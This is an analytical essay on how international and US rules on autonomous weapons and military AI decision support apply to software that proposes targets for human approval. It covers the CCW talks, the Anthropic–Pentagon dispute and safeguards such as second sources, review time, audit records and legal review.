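The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and requires people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before forces field it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if the military need is urgent, but cannot waive the legal review.

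Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. The directive defines them as weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected, though their software may find, identify and prioritise potential targets for the operator. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover the program that proposes the municipal building in the invented port campaign, which runs on a computer at headquarters. The bomb is not autonomous either, because an officer chose the building. His choice took fifteen seconds, but it counts as a selection because the directive sets no minimum standard for how he makes one.

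The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, covers decision support. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and can guard against automation bias. States should also give each system a defined use, test it for that use throughout its life, and document it well enough for their own personnel to audit it.

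The passage on training applies more directly to the approving officer than anything in the directive, but the declaration is not legally binding. A government that endorses it could give its officers a one-hour slide presentation and claim to have trained them. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch criticises declarations of this kind for their abstract language of "responsibility", which it fears could obscure duties that states already have.

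### The expert group's text

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it should be binding. The group's drafts stated that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines, a statement Stop Killer Robots welcomed in *Box V* (2026).

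According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft of July 2026 prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. The draft also required testing in realistic and variable conditions, and human judgement and control, with four measures for putting that judgement and control into practice. The weapon's operation had to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* recorded that some participants had complained before the March session that agreed language on several of these qualities was missing.

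In the final week the chair made further changes to win over the remaining delegations, which he explained in a session that the United Nations (2026) transcribed automatically. He removed a paragraph that dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Under an earlier version, in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), states were not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The chair said that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" might weaken duties states already had.

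Because the chair thought it was difficult to ensure that somebody understands a system, he also changed the text to require only that the system can be understood. A system that its engineers can explain might satisfy this wording even if the officer on duty does not understand it.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, but its members did not agree on what its wording meant. The phrase "human judgement and control" had become "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the original order but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey said that neither term creates a legal standard beyond existing law or requires constant direct control of a weapon, according to another United Nations transcript.

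The ICRC considered the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but wanted two more rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of people or aimed at them, because a machine would have trouble recognising someone who is wounded or surrendering. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because a civilian object such as a bus may carry soldiers one day and civilians the next.

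The second rule would have barred an autonomous weapon from attacking the municipal building, because the missile brigade's presence could make the building a military objective only through its use. But the rule would not have stopped an officer from approving a strike on the building based on a program's output.

### The vote in New York and the compromise in Geneva

In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The ICRC understood it as a call to negotiate an instrument. The committee decides by majority, and its resolutions do not oblige states to join a treaty. Parties to the weapons convention decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

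The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. That is well below the 163 that voted for the General Assembly resolution, partly because the General Assembly has many more members than the convention and partly because a vote for a resolution commits a government to less than a negotiating mandate does.

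Supporters of international rules on autonomous weapons argue that the weapons are spreading faster than the rules. The UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC made this case in a joint appeal in August (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). The ICRC warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that people who use such weapons "likely will not know who or what will be struck". The UN human rights office says armed groups and criminals may get hold of weapons that target people, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

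The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Britain, France and Germany also resisted being bound, according to BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a short summary of a Guardian report. The United States and Russia have argued for years that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, and the United States has added that autonomy could spare civilians by making attacks more precise. Turkey did not want the experts' work to become the basis for a binding instrument.

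Existing law already forbids attacks whose effects cannot be limited, as opponents of a protocol point out. But that rule leaves each government to decide how predictable a weapon must be, and a protocol could set a common standard. Supporters could also negotiate a treaty in another forum by majority vote, although it would not bind the military powers that stayed out.

The conference settled on a two-year mandate, which changes nothing for an officer approving strikes now. The expert group is to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, A News reported, and a binding protocol remains possible. Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement",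 while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

### How an approval takes software outside the rules

An officer's approval counts as human intervention, however brief it is. A program that needs this approval is therefore not an autonomous weapon, and the Geneva talks on such weapons do not cover it.

| Text | Legal force | Does it reach software that only proposes targets? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57 of Additional Protocol I | Binds the treaty's parties | Yes, because the duty falls on whoever decides upon the attack |
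| Directive 3000.09 | Binds the US Department of Defense | Only as part of a weapon system |
| Political Declaration | None | Yes, in general terms |
| Expert group's text | None so far | No |

If a treaty banned autonomous attacks on people, an army could avoid the ban by adding an officer who presses "accept". Blanchard and Bruun warn that a decision-support system effectively becomes an autonomous weapon when its operator approves recommendations passively. To prevent this, a treaty would need some test of what the officer contributes, such as whether he has evidence besides the program's output.

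Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, write that governments could bring decision support into the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process for it, or take no specific approach to it. They consider all three options defensible and say the choice depends on what states are politically willing to do, but they recommend that states examine whether they need a separate process.

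Adding decision support to the Geneva talks would use a decade's work on human control. But it would also give states that dislike binding rules another issue to dispute, in a forum where each has a veto, so a separate process looks more practical. The General Assembly has already arranged informal exchanges on military AI, held in Geneva in June 2026, though they had no mandate to negotiate.

Human Rights Watch used those exchanges to call for an immediate moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states could ensure, among other things, that the systems are predictable and traceable and that their speed and scale stay within what their users can mentally handle. Guyot and Moyes, writing for Article 36, want rules that prevent AI from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. They also want people to have a right to keep their personal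 data out of targeting systems, and they want states to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm results.

A right to withhold data would be hard to exercise against an enemy's intelligence service, though it could restrain companies that hold the data. The moratorium on AI-generated targets might not have covered the school at Minab, because that target apparently came from an old database. The demand that people be able to keep up with the software addresses that case better, because it also applies to targets that people found themselves.

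### A supplier's limits

In early 2026 Anthropic, whose model Claude was reportedly part of Maven, tried to set limits that governments had not set. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to permit any lawful use of their models. In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the company's exclusions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. He argued that current models were too unreliable to run such weapons, but he did not object to the weapons on principle.

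Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the measure in court.

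The Pentagon had a reasonable point about authority. Voters cannot remove a chief executive, and a company that can forbid autonomous weapons could later forbid something more useful. But a supplier knows its model's weaknesses better than most customers do, and product safety normally requires manufacturers to warn against dangerous uses. If the Pentagon really had no plans for the two uses, the exclusions would have restricted it little in practice.

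The dispute also shows how narrow a supplier's limits can be. Anthropic's exclusion, like the treaty talks, concerned weapons that act without a person. It allowed Claude to rank targets for an officer to approve, however little time he had. A supplier may also be unable to see how a customer uses its model on classified networks, and the customer can switch to a competitor's. A contract can usefully state what a model has not been tested for, but only the armed force can ensure that an officer checks the model's advice.

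### Training and a second source

The Political Declaration calls for training, which can correct false beliefs about what a program does. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, which it did not do, and a short briefing could have prevented the misunderstanding. Reviewers also need to know how often the program is wrong in the conditions they face, such as snow or an unfamiliar city, and to practise on examples of its mistakes.

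The evidence that such training works is suggestive at best. The West Point experiment could not show that education explained the cadets' better results, and the ethics training in Iraq did not concern software. An armed force could test its own course fairly cheaply by giving trained and untrained officers the same set of proposals, some of them wrong.

A second source reduces wrong identifications, provided that it does not use the same data as the first. In the earlier hypothetical list of 27,000 fighters and 9,400 other people, 26 per cent of the names were wrong. Suppose staff keep only the names that a second source confirms, and that it confirms 90 per cent of the fighters and 10 per cent of the others. The list then contains 24,300 fighters and 940 other people, so less than 4 per cent of the names are wrong. If the second source uses the same phone records as the first, and therefore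 confirms 90 per cent of the others too, 8,460 of them remain and 26 per cent of the names are still wrong.

Israel's experience gives indirect support for requiring a second source. The IDF reportedly relaxed its rule on sources at the start of the war, but no published figures show how many more people were wrongly identified as a result. The case for a second source therefore depends mostly on arithmetic, which is sound as long as someone checks where each source got its information.

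### Time to review, and old targets

Protected review time is a minimum period that a commander cannot shorten to meet a quota. It is meant to prevent approvals like the twenty-second checks in Gaza. Human Rights Watch argues that although Article 57 requires only feasible precautions, an armed force that chooses a faster method should not be able to use the resulting hurry as an excuse. In Estonia in 2025, the British army tested ASGARD, a system meant to cut targeting from hours or days to minutes. The same software could improve verification if the hours saved went to checking targets rather than to more strikes.

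A minimum review time of half an hour per target looks manageable for planned targets. Reviewing the 1,000 targets that US forces hit on the first day of the Iran war would take 500 hours, or one day's work for 42 people on twelve-hour shifts. Finding 42 people who can read imagery and know the region is harder, but a country preparing for a war of this size has time to look for them. A minimum would make less sense for a crew facing an incoming missile.

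Time alone does little to protect civilians. The Kabul strike killed civilians after eight hours of surveillance. Cadets in the West Point experiment had only seven or ten seconds, so we can't infer from it how much ten minutes would help. A minimum review period would probably help most if the reviewer had to use the time to look for evidence that the target had been misidentified.

Re-checking old targets addresses a better-documented failure. Outdated or uncorrected entries contributed to the strikes on the Minab school in 2026 and the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. A database could block any entry older than, say, six months until someone attaches a recent image and a note on who uses the place. The rule should require new evidence, because staff had reviewed the school's entry several times without correcting it.

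Software is well suited to this work because it can compare thousands of images overnight and leave the doubtful cases to analysts. The only public evidence that Palantir's new function in Maven works is one anonymous account. Even so, this is one of the easier safeguards to justify, because it is cheap and two well-documented disasters show the need for it.

### Records and legal review

A record of who relied on what would make it easier to learn from a strike and to hold someone responsible for it. The US military, for example, could not say whether Maven had been involved in the al-Qaim strike. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that audit trails, which have been discussed in the debate on autonomous weapons, could also be used for decision support programs, which may influence decisions long before anyone considers an attack.

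For the municipal building, a useful record would show which version of the program proposed it as a target, what score the officer saw, whether he opened the images, and how long he took. It should also name whoever set the cut-off score and the pace. Otherwise investigators would have strong evidence against the officer but very little against the people who gave him only fifteen seconds to decide.

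The *Vincennes* investigators benefited from such evidence because they had the ship's data tapes. But a record made during an attack does not prevent that attack, and nobody has shown that logging makes reviewers more careful. The record is mainly useful for later strikes, if someone is allowed to read it.

Legal review comes before a system enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break the law in some or all circumstances. Blanchard and Bruun write that it is unsettled whether this requirement covers decision-support software. The ICRC argues that it does if the software is built into a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons. On that reading, a review would cover both the program that proposed the municipal building and a language model that suggests munitions.

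A review can catch a program that its users do not understand or that performs badly in a new place. Testing exposed the US Air Force's "confidently wrong" system. Human Rights Watch cautions that tests and simulations give only a partial picture of how AI systems fail, and that data from one war may be a poor guide to another. Some algorithms, for example, did well in Afghanistan but badly in the Philippines.

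Software also changes after lawyers have approved it, sometimes overnight, as Maven's algorithms did during the war in Ukraine. A full review after every update would be impractical, but an armed force can keep a standard set of test cases, including schools, clinics and disused barracks, and rerun them after each change. If the new version proposes a school as a target and the old one did not, lawyers should review the new version before an approving officer sees its proposals.
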